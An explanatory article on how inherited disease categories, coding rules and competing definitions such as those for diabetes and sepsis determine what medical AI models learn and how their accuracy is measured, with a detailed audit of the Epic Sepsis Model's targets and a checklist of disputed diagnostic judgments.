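# How fixed disease categories shape medical AI, and what happens when the categories change

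## Disease categories and how medical AI learns from them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) systems that predict, detect or record illness mostly learn from the records of past patients. Clinicians and coding staff have already sorted those patients into disease categories, and those categories determine which of a system's answers count as correct. A model that estimates the risk of diabetes, for example, learns from patients with and without a diabetes code in their records. Governments, standards bodies and medical societies created most of these categories for other purposes, such as counting deaths and paying hospitals, and they also revise them. On 1 October 2015, the United States replaced its entire list of diagnosis codes, and much of what researchers know about how changing categories affect models comes from that switch.

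### Code sets, terminologies and consensus definitions

A code set is a fixed list of codes for diagnoses or procedures. The best known is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes and several countries adapt. The US versions are ICD-10-CM ("clinical modification") for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for hospital procedures. An ICD-10-CM code has three to seven characters, and each added character narrows the meaning. For example, E11 is the category for type 2 diabetes, and E11.9 is the code for type 2 diabetes without complications.

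ICD is a classification, so every case must be assigned to a category in order to be counted. According to SNOMED International's *What is the difference between a classification such as ICD-10 or ICPC*, a classification is exhaustive because leftover categories such as "not elsewhere classified" cover almost everything without its own category. Rules and an index guide coders to the right category.

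A terminology is meant for the person who writes the record. The main example is SNOMED CT, which SNOMED International owns. According to the *SNOMED CT FAQs* from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), it consists of concepts, descriptions and relationships. Each concept has a unique number, descriptions attach ordinary words and synonyms to a concept, and relationships link concepts and help define them. Type 2 diabetes is concept 44054006, and a relationship places it under diabetes in general, so a program can find every kind of diabetes by following the links.

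Neither E11.9 nor concept 44054006 includes a blood-sugar threshold. Thresholds are set by consensus definitions, which are criteria that a panel of experts has agreed on for diagnosing a disease. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, a study that checked hospital codes against laboratory results, sets out the criteria of the American Diabetes Association (ADA). Under these criteria, a nonpregnant adult has diabetes if their A1C (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) is at least 6.5%, their fasting glucose is at least 126 mg/dL, or their glucose is at least 200 mg/dL two hours after a standard sugar drink. A random reading of 200 mg/dL or more also suffices in someone with classic symptoms. Unless the blood sugar is unmistakably high, the diagnosis requires two abnormal results. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also has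 a consensus definition, but a more contested one.

In the broad sense, a "clinical ontology" is any structured system of medical categories and the relations between them, which includes all of these. The boundaries between these systems are not always sharp. For example, ICD-11, the newest revision, combines a statistical classification of more than 17,000 categories with a built-in terminology, as WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.

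### Why ICD exists and who revises the categories

The ICD's precursor was the 1893 International List of Causes of Death, and US payers began using the American version of the ninth revision for reimbursement in 1983 (Kim and Beckwith, 2010, *The coming wave of change*). The ICD is still used both to record causes of death and to set payments. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* lists death certificates, cancer registries, quality measurement and research among its purposes, along with payment schemes in which a hospital receives a lump sum for each patient in a statistically similar group.

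WHO's member states adopt each revision of the ICD by vote. The sixth took effect in 1948 and later ones in 1958, 1968, 1979, 1993 and 2022, with the gap between revisions growing from ten years to twenty-nine. Each country then introduces the new revision on its own schedule. In May 2024 WHO counted 132 member states and areas at some stage of adopting ICD-11, but only 14 had begun to collect or report data with it. Between revisions, WHO updates ICD-11 every year in response to proposals, according to 2025 slides on the website of ÚZIS, the Czech health statistics institute. WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) is dated 16 February.

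In the United States, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), maintains ICD-10-CM. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the large public insurance programmes, maintain ICD-10-PCS. The two agencies hear proposals at public meetings, but the Department of Health and Human Services makes the decisions later, according to CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee*. The main yearly changes take effect each 1 October. For October 2026, *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, from ACDIS, a trade association for staff who check clinical documentation, reported 190 new diagnosis codes, 30 deletions and four revisions. NCHS, CMS, the American Hospital Association and an association of health-records professionals must all approve the rules for applying the codes, so hospitals have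 a say in rules that affect their own bills.

SNOMED International releases a new international edition of SNOMED CT every month, and the US edition appears each March and September. Consensus definitions have no common schedule. The ADA reissues its standards every year, but its diagnostic thresholds for type 2 diabetes have not changed since at least 2016. Other panels keep a definition for a decade and then rewrite it.

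### From a consultation to a code

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about tiredness. Her A1C is 6.9%, and a second test two weeks later gives 7.0%, so she meets the ADA criteria for diabetes. The doctor picks "type 2 diabetes" from a menu, and the record software stores the matching SNOMED CT concept.

To bill for the visit, the practice needs an ICD-10-CM code. NLM publishes a mapping, a table that translates codes from one set into another, to suggest candidates, and recommends that the clinician or a professional coder review them. The coder looks up the diagnosis in an alphabetical index, checks it against the full list of codes, and enters E11.9. If the doctor has prescribed tablets for long-term use to lower her blood sugar, the coder adds Z79.84.

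The coder never needs the A1C results. Under CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), the clinician's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, regardless of the clinical criteria behind the diagnosis. If the doctor had written the same words after one borderline test, the code would still be E11.9.

Other rules fill gaps in the notes. If the doctor writes "diabetes" without a type, the coder must choose type 2, even for a patient on insulin, so a person with type 1 diabetes can be recorded as having type 2. If the woman also has chronic kidney disease, the coder links it to her diabetes unless the doctor documents that the two are unrelated or another rule requires an explicit link. These rules keep billing consistent, but they also add conclusions to the record that no clinician wrote down.

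### From a code to a feature and a target

Her code can now be reused. CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition* distinguishes primary users, who assign codes, from secondary users, who use already coded data for surveillance or research. AI developers are secondary users. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages: staff and devices collect data during care, engineers extract the data into a data warehouse, and researchers reshape it to train a model.

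A feature is a piece of recorded information that a model uses as input. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need admission within a year. The woman's row in the training table has a 1 in the column for E11.9. In a simple model, training gives that column a weight that depends on how often patients with a 1 there needed admission, after accounting for the other columns.

A target, or label, is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Suppose another team wants to use age, weight and blood pressure to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years. The team uses old records to label everyone who received an E11 code in that time as 1 and everyone else as 0. The woman gets a 1. A neighbour with the same blood sugar who never saw a doctor gets a 0, so training lowers the model's score for people like the neighbour.

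Teams that distrust single codes write a phenotype rule, which sets explicit criteria for deciding from the record whether a patient counts as having a condition. A rule for diabetes might require an E11 code on two separate dates, or one such code plus a prescription for a glucose-lowering drug. Some teams don't use codes at all. *The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) Combined with Explainable Machine Learning* built its target from blood tests at a single visit, using the ADA's 2026 thresholds, and combined prediabetes and diabetes into one positive group. By contrast, systems such as the one in *Automatic International Classification of Diseases Coding System* predict the ICD codes themselves from clinical text.

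Albu and colleagues warn about using diagnosis codes as prediction targets in hospital data, because coders typically enter them after discharge, for payment, and without the time at which the diagnosis arose. The codes may also record too little or too much. An emergency visit may produce a code for the presenting complaint only, while an admission produces codes for every chronic disease as well. A model that runs during a hospital stay cannot use that stay's discharge codes as input, because they do not exist yet, but it can use codes from earlier stays.

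### Inherited categories as hidden specifications

In AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, a specification describes what a system should do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes specifications as the rules people use to convey the behaviour they want, including the loss function, the formula that measures during training how far a model's output is from the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that flaws can occur in the training data as well as in the reward a system receives. On this view, the column of 0s and 1s in the diabetes table is part of the specification, regardless of what is written in the project document.

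Teams that write that a model "predicts type 2 diabetes" rarely add that a person counts as diabetic when a clinician has said so and a coder has entered E11. The coding rules supply that definition, so the category is a hidden specification. It determines what the model treats as correct, but the developers inherited it and did not state it as a design choice.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes specification from validation, which checks that the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. Testing on held-out patients does not validate the specification here, because the test labels come from the same codes as the training labels. A low score for the untested neighbour therefore counts as correct in both training and testing.

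An inherited category can still be the right one, depending on the purpose. The E11 code suits an insurer that wants to forecast next year's diabetes claims, but a clinic looking for people with undiagnosed diabetes would find that the code labels them healthy. Written definitions also differ. Under the FINDRISC team's thresholds, a person with a fasting glucose of 5.8 mmol/L (about 104 mg/dL) and no other abnormal result is a positive case. *Associations of Different Definitions of Prediabetes and Diabetes* notes that WHO starts prediabetes at 6.1 mmol/L, which would exclude that person.

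### Code change, redefinition and coding practice

A code change alters the codes but leaves the disease concept roughly the same. For example, "hypertrophy of tonsils alone" was 474.11 in ICD-9-CM and is J35.1 in ICD-10-CM (*Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*). Small code changes happen every year. Since 1 October 2025, a patient who has kept an A1C below 6.5% for at least three months without diabetes drugs can receive the new code E11.A, for type 2 diabetes in remission (Marso and Hughes, 2025, *Annual ICD-10-CM update includes new diabetes code*). If the invented patient meets these criteria and her doctor documents the remission, a phenotype rule that looks only for E11.9 will no longer include her, but one that accepts any code beginning with E11 still will.

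A redefinition changes the criteria for a disease, so different patients count as having it. Until 2003 the ADA set the lower limit for what is now prediabetes at a fasting glucose of 6.1 mmol/L, as WHO still does. It then lowered the limit to 5.6, so people with a reading of 5.8 entered the category although their glucose had not changed.

The way clinicians and coders actually use the codes, called coding practice, can change while the code set stays the same. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and pneumonia often occur together, and a hospital must list one diagnosis first. From 1 October 2016, the coding rules required COPD to be listed first, and a year later they left the order to the coder's discretion. The notes to *Most Common Diagnoses for Inpatient Stays*, a set of US hospital statistics, attribute a break in the rankings of both conditions to the rule change. A model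 predicting pneumonia as the main diagnosis would have had the same break in its target, with no new code to alert its owners.

### The US switch of 1 October 2015

The United States had used ICD-9-CM since 1979. According to CDC, its content was out of date and its structure had too little room for new codes. It also made data on deaths and illness hard to compare, because US officials had classified deaths under ICD-10 since 1999 while hospitals and doctors still coded illness under ICD-9-CM. CDC reported that a federal rule of 31 July 2014 required ICD-9-CM through 30 September 2015 and the new ICD-10 code sets from the next day. The rule applied to everyone covered by HIPAA, the law that governs electronic health transactions.

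The number of diagnosis codes rose almost fivefold, from 14,567 permissible ICD-9-CM codes in 2015 to 71,486 ICD-10-CM codes in 2017, according to *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020). *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016* gives 69,823 for the new set; totals differ a little because the list changes every year. The number of codes related to diabetes grew more, roughly tenfold. Much of the added detail concerns the side of the body, the severity of a condition or the circumstances of an injury.

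Ellis and colleagues studied insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes in the first month after the switch. The mix of patients by age, sex and type of insurance plan hardly changed, though the recorded rates of some diseases jumped. Such an abrupt switch is rare in health data, and it lets researchers compare a model's performance just before and just after the codes change.

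### Four ways to judge a model

The AUROC, also known as the c-statistic, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with diabetes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with diabetes scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

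Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's positive results that are correct under the definition in use. If a model flags 160 patients and 80 of them have the disease, the PPV is 50%. If an expert panel then tightens the criteria so that only 50 of the 160 still qualify, the PPV falls to 31%, even though the model and the patients are the same.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A model that gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk is well calibrated if about 20 of them develop the condition. If coders start recording the condition more readily, so that 30 of the patients receive the code, the observed rate is 15% and the model's estimates are too low. The AUROC may not change, so a developer who reports only the AUROC can miss the problem.

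A temporal split means training on earlier patients and testing on later ones, instead of mixing all years at random. A hypothetical dataset might have 8,000 patients, 1,000 from each year from 2010 to 2017. With a random split, about 28% of patients in both the training and test groups come from after the switch to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015. The training data then already includes the new codes, so the test gives little indication of how the model would have performed when they were introduced. Splitting at the switch date gives 5,750 training patients, none with an ICD-10-CM code, and 2,250 test patients, nearly all with only ICD-10-CM codes. Treatments and patients also change over the years, so a drop in performance on the later group doesn't prove that the codes caused it.

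## Writing down what a model was trained to predict

The 0s and 1s that a model learns from come out of a query that somebody wrote. A buyer or auditor who wants to know the real target has to recover that query, or describe it closely enough that another analyst could rebuild the same column from the same records. The useful documents are the code that produced the labels, the vendor's technical brief and the supplements to published validations. The procedure has seven steps:

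1. State the outcome in one sentence with a time limit, such as "receives an E11 code within five years".
2. Write out the phenotype rule in full, with every "and", "or" and "at least two".
3. List the codes and the version of the code set. Data from both sides of 1 October 2015 need two lists.
4. Record each threshold with its unit, and with the baseline if the rule depends on a change.
5. Record the timing rule: the moment at which a case starts, and how long before it a prediction still counts.
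6. List the exclusions and count the positive cases that each one removes.
7. Write down who chose each entry: an expert panel, the vendor, a local analyst, or nobody in particular because the software supplied a default.

Some targets need little documentation. Death rates vary between hospitals, but hospitals typically agree on what counts as an in-hospital death, according to *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a review of sepsis models. Sepsis is much harder to define, and it shows why each step is needed.

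### Turning Sepsis-3 into a rule on records

Sepsis-3, the third consensus definition of sepsis, published by an international task force in 2016, describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Hospital records have no entry for an abnormal response, so researchers use two stand-ins. Suspected infection means a clinician took a culture (a sample to test for microbes) and gave antibiotics at about the same time. Organ dysfunction means a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. In the original score, a patient whose creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear) rises from 0.9 to 2.1 mg/dL gains 2 points from that result alone. SOFA-2, a 2025 revision, changes parts of the scoring,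 so the sheet should name the version.

A computer can only check whether antibiotics and a culture came "at about the same time" if it is given exact time limits. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, published the code for their rule. They required at least two doses of antibiotics within 96 hours. If the antibiotic came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours, and if the culture came first, the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours. Suspicion of infection began at the earlier of the two events. The SOFA score also had to reach 2 points above its initial value within a window around that time, which in the main analysis ran from 24 hours before to 12 hours after.

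Changing the time window or the baseline can move a large share of patients in or out of the sepsis category. *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients* (Verboom, Frencken and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two Dutch intensive care units. Among 1,081 patients with a suspected infection on admission, 90% met Sepsis-3 with a four-day window for the SOFA rise, 68% met it with a two-day window, and 96% met it when any score of 2 or more counted, with no rise required. Among 501 patients who caught an infection during their stay, the same three rules gave 52%, 22% and 99%. Patients who have already spent days in intensive care usually have failing organs before the new infection starts, so a rule without a baseline counts the old damage as sepsis.

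### Three readings of when sepsis begins

Sepsis-3 does not specify when sepsis begins, and published models use different onset times. Some use the time of organ dysfunction, others the time of suspected infection, and others whichever came first. Suppose a patient enters intensive care with a SOFA score of 3, and the score reaches 5 at hour 14. Doctors take a blood culture at hour 20 and start antibiotics at hour 23. If onset is the time of suspected infection, sepsis begins at hour 20. Under the other two definitions, it begins at hour 14. An alert at hour 16 is therefore four hours early or two hours late, depending on the definition.

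Cohen and colleagues applied all three readings to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital. Depending on the reading and the SOFA window, they found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis. For each reading, they trained three kinds of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead: gradient-boosted decision trees, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), and a Cox model (a standard statistical method for time-to-event data). The table shows each model's AUROC on test patients, with results from a second run, described below, in brackets.

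| Onset of sepsis | Boosted trees | LSTM | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ dysfunction | 0.832 (0.832) | 0.805 (0.796) | 0.799 (0.785) |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 (0.851) | 0.856 (0.805) | 0.844 (0.795) |
| Earlier of the two | 0.829 (0.829) | 0.793 (0.793) | 0.780 (0.780) |

Changing the onset rule moved the AUROC by 0 to 0.06, and changing the model moved it by 0.01 to 0.05. The boosted trees scored highest under every rule. But the worst model under the suspicion rule (0.844) scored higher than the best model under the earlier-event rule (0.829), so someone comparing two papers without checking their onset rules could pick the weaker model. The suspicion rule gave the highest scores throughout, although the team considered organ dysfunction the most clinically meaningful time of sepsis onset.

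Much of the gap arose because the team excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care, and the onset rule decides who those patients are. Someone whose organs failed at hour 3 and whose culture came at hour 10 stays in the data under the suspicion reading and drops out under the other two. In the second run, the researchers removed the same early cases under all three readings. The gap between the best and worst readings shrank from 6.3 points to 1.2 for the LSTM, and from 4.0 to 2.2 for the boosted trees. They concluded that the earlier-event reading had looked harder to predict mainly because using it removed more of the patients who developed sepsis soon after admission. An auditor who skipped step 6 and recorded only the definition would have blamed the definition for the part of the gap that the exclusion caused.

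### Who counts as septic under competing criteria

Sepsis also has definitions other than Sepsis-3, and hospitals use several of them at once. CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed to count cases across the country, requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction. Medicare uses the SEP-1 measure to judge hospitals' sepsis care. Sepsis-1, from the early 1990s, requires an infection and signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast pulse. Hospitals also assign sepsis codes for billing. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied all five to 286,759 hospital stays at one centre in St. Louis.

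| Criteria | Share of stays | Hours from admission to onset | Died in hospital | Had a sepsis discharge code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 4.4% | 4.6 | 24.1% | 54.5% |
| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 22.5% | 48.5% |
| ICD codes | 7.2% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 18.8% | 40.1% |
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 2.9 | 13.6% | 37.4% |

An auditor who compared only totals could miss that two definitions of sepsis select different patients. Billing codes and Sepsis-3 picked out almost the same number of patients, but only 40.1% of the Sepsis-3 patients had a sepsis code. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event shared 7,763 stays, which was 36% of the Sepsis-3 stays and 62% of the Adult Sepsis Event stays. In the Dutch data on infections caught in intensive care, researchers who attended daily ward rounds and applied older criteria counted 54% of patients as septic, against 52% under Sepsis-3.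 The two methods agreed on only 58% of individual patients.

The St. Louis stays date from January 2012 to January 2018, a period that includes the switch to ICD-10-CM, so the billing-based definition needs two code lists. Even within one code set, codes and bedside criteria do not always identify the same patients. *A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021) compared several ICD-10-based rules in over 22,000 intensive care patients. Most of the rules agreed with each other on who had sepsis but disagreed considerably with the bedside criteria, Sepsis-3.

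The evidence is mixed on which label gives the better model. In that comparison, two of three algorithms did better when trained on Sepsis-3 labels than on the others. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, instead found higher AUROCs with ICD-based labels. It attributes this to a difference in the task, since codes correspond to a later stage, when clinicians have confirmed the illness, while Sepsis-3 is closer to the first physical signs. The higher AUROCs are not a reason to choose ICD-based labels, because they come from an easier task.

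### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the patient's features and limits how large the weights can grow. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher who helped test the model, described what it was trained to predict in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted every patient billed for sepsis as a case, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

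The sheet therefore records the outcome as "a clinician recognises sepsis and the hospital bills for it". A patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as a negative case. The model also learns to raise its score when doctors act, which is when they need the score least.

Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021), the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 (33%) of the 2,552 with sepsis, so its PPV was 12%.

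Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the result, objecting that the researchers had set a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital. The company also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the 33% and the 12%, since a higher one gives fewer false alarms and more missed cases, but it doesn't affect the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis, and said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The validation changed the definition, the timing and the hospital together, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from each.

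A later study at the same centre isolated the timing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model on 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and changed only the point at which they stopped counting its predictions:

- With every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87.
- With only those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62.
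- With only those made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test (a blood marker of poor circulation), antibiotics or fluids, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model also uses antibiotics as an input. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, meaning that the input contains traces of the answer. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the team suspected some inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

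Less information exists early in a stay, which could also explain part of the fall. To check this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third test, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 suggests how much any model would lose from the earlier cut-off, and the Epic model lost 0.15. The evidence that the Epic model's predictions reflected doctors' suspicions is good but indirect, and it comes from one medical centre.

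### What version 2 changed

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, released it in August 2022, and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Each health system now trains the model on its own past patients to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on version 2 and more than 100 organisations still on version 1, so an auditor should ask for the version number first.

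*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the study counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. The new target may explain some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the algorithm and the training data. The study also used Sepsis-3 for the test, which favours version 2 because it was trained on that definition.

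It is less certain that version 2 has removed the echo. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely weaknesses of version 1, and write that version 2 addressed earlier concerns. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, still list medication administration among the inputs of version 2, so a buyer should ask which drugs are included. They ran the model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Under Sepsis-3, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off predictions at the first lactate order, but did not fall when they cut them off at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic.

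The Sepsis-3 label also depends on what doctors do. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, a septic patient who is not given antibiotics is labeled as not having sepsis. Clinicians at their four sites could see the alerts, and an alert that prompts a culture and antibiotics helps create the label that makes it count as correct. Sepsis rates at these sites stayed close to their historical levels, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

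Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, since they had no usable score. These patients made up 9.8% of the septic patients at one site and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan.

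Results also depend on what the testers count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* describes how some testers take a model's highest score before onset, while others evaluate it a fixed number of hours ahead. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four sites, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 when testers counted one result per encounter. The AUROC was 0.76 when they counted every prediction separately and used sepsis at any later point in the stay as the outcome. The sheet therefore needs an eighth line, for the scoring unit.

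The phenotype line needs more than the name "Sepsis-3". Cohen and colleagues accepted a first antibiotic dose from 24 hours before the culture to 72 hours after it, while Wong and colleagues accepted one from 72 hours before the culture order to 24 hours after. A patient who started antibiotics two days before the culture is a possible case only under Wong's rule. Dutta and colleagues, who tested the same product as Wong's team, counted time from the culture or antibiotic, while Wong's team counted from when the patient first met the criteria.

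### Whether small differences wash out in large data

A developer might answer that such details matter in a few hundred intensive care stays but average out over hundreds of thousands. The worry about small samples is fair, since Cohen and colleagues' test sets had between 140 and 317 admissions.

The answer depends on the kind of disagreement. Suppose a label is wrong for a share r of patients, chosen at random. A patient whose true probability of sepsis is p then has a positive label with probability

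p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p.

As long as r is below one half, this rises with p, so the developer is right that a model with enough data still ranks patients in the right order. But its risk estimates will be wrong. With r at 5%, for example, it will estimate a risk of 6.8% for a patient whose true risk is 2%.

Two definitions of sepsis systematically classify certain patients differently, such as those with long-standing organ failure or those who had only one dose of antibiotics. Training on more data therefore makes a model better at reproducing whichever definition was used to label its data. Testing on more patients reduces the random error of an AUROC, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients, but does not shrink the gap between its true values under the two definitions.

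Dutta and colleagues took one version 2 model, trained on Sepsis-3 labels from about 250,000 encounters, and tested it against three sepsis definitions in 198,494 later encounters. Its AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Adult Sepsis Event, with 95% confidence intervals that were about 0.01 wide and did not overlap. At a balanced alert threshold, the PPV was 6.8%, 11.4% and 5.9% respectively, and the median warning before onset was 4.5, 3.4 and 1.4 hours. The model therefore had its best AUROC and longest warning under SEP-1, but its best PPV under Sepsis-3. Part of the difference in PPV arose because 2.9% of encounters met Sepsis-3 and only 1.2% met SEP-1.

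Some details of the definition have little effect on measured performance. When Cohen and colleagues changed the length of the SOFA window, the number of cases changed considerably but the AUROC hardly moved. A developer can't tell in advance which details are harmless, but rerunning the test with each plausible alternative usually takes little work, because the model does not need retraining.

### A completed specification sheet

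The sheet below describes version 2 of the Epic model as Wong and colleagues tested it. Each health system should fill in its own sheet, because the training data differ from site to site.

| Line | Entry | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2, tuned on each site's past adult inpatients | Epic; each site supplied the data |
| Outcome | Sepsis during an emergency visit or hospital stay | Epic |
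| Phenotype rule | Sepsis-3: suspected infection plus organ dysfunction | The 2016 task force wrote it; Epic adopted it for training and Wong and colleagues for testing |
| Codes and version | No diagnosis codes in the outcome; diagnoses are among the inputs, so the ICD version matters there | Epic |
| Thresholds | A body fluid culture and at least two antibiotic doses; SOFA at least 2 points above the encounter baseline | The task force for the 2 points; Wong and colleagues for the rest of the test rule |
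| Time windows | First antibiotic from 72 hours before to 24 hours after the culture order; organ dysfunction from 48 hours before to 24 hours after suspected infection | Wong and colleagues; ask Epic for the windows used in training |
| Onset | First time the patient meets the full rule; later scores do not count | Wong and colleagues |
| Exclusions | Patients who met the criteria, died or left before a first score; patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count (9.8% to 30.1% of cases) | Wong and colleagues, the blood-count rule on Epic's advice |
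| Scoring unit | One result per encounter, with separate results per prediction over 4 hours, 12 hours and the whole stay | Wong and colleagues |
| Known gap | Septic patients who never received cultures and antibiotics count as healthy | Inherited with Sepsis-3 |

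## Finding the disputed judgments inside a category

The last column of a specification sheet records who chose each entry. Some of those choices are routine, but others involve questions on which competent experts disagree, such as the criteria for sepsis, and the model's accuracy figures then depend on the choice made. The checklist below covers five kinds of judgment that a category can contain.

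| Judgment | Question to ask | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Where a threshold falls | Does another expert body use a different cut-off? | High blood pressure from 130/80 or from 140/90 |
| What counts as an illness | Has the body in charge of the category removed it or moved it? | Homosexuality until 1973; gender incongruence |
| What belongs in one group | Which older or rival categories does this one merge or split? | Asperger's syndrome and autism |
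| What the record stands in for | What did staff record, and what does the user want to know? | Health costs in place of health need |
| Whether race enters a formula | Would the same measurement give a different result for someone of another race? | The kidney-function equation before 2021 |

### Where the threshold falls

A blood pressure reading gives the systolic pressure, when the heart beats, and the diastolic pressure, between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. Until 2017, US guidelines defined hypertension (high blood pressure) as 140/90 or higher. That year, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold to 130/80. Reaching either number is enough to count as hypertension.

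In a national survey of 9,623 US adults from 2011 to 2014, 31.9% had hypertension under the older definition and 45.6% under the new one, so the change in definition alone gave almost 14 in every 100 adults a different label. The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. The American societies kept the 130/80 threshold in 2025, and the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) puts the share of US adults with high blood pressure at 46.7%.

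The European Society of Cardiology still starts hypertension at 140/90, but it added "elevated blood pressure" to the title of its guideline because the risk of heart disease rises continuously with pressure (ESC, 2024). Zuin, Tognola and colleagues (2025) write in *Advances in Hypertension Management* that Europe kept the higher threshold because of worries that a lower one would lead to too much medical treatment, and because strong evidence for a lower one is lacking in people at low risk.

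US doctors do not all accept the American cutoff either. Lin (2022) recounts in *AAFP Publishes Practice Guideline With Blood Pressure Targets for Adults With Hypertension* that primary care groups declined to join the cardiologists' guideline panel, partly because of conflicts of interest. An earlier expert committee had raised the treatment threshold for most older adults to 150/90.

### What counts as an illness

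The American Psychiatric Association lists the conditions it regards as mental disorders in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The first edition, in 1952, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". In December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove it from the manual. In *Out of DSM*, Drescher (2015) considers gay activism the most important catalyst, but the activists could also point to research on people who were not psychiatric patients. For example, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had compared the test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men.

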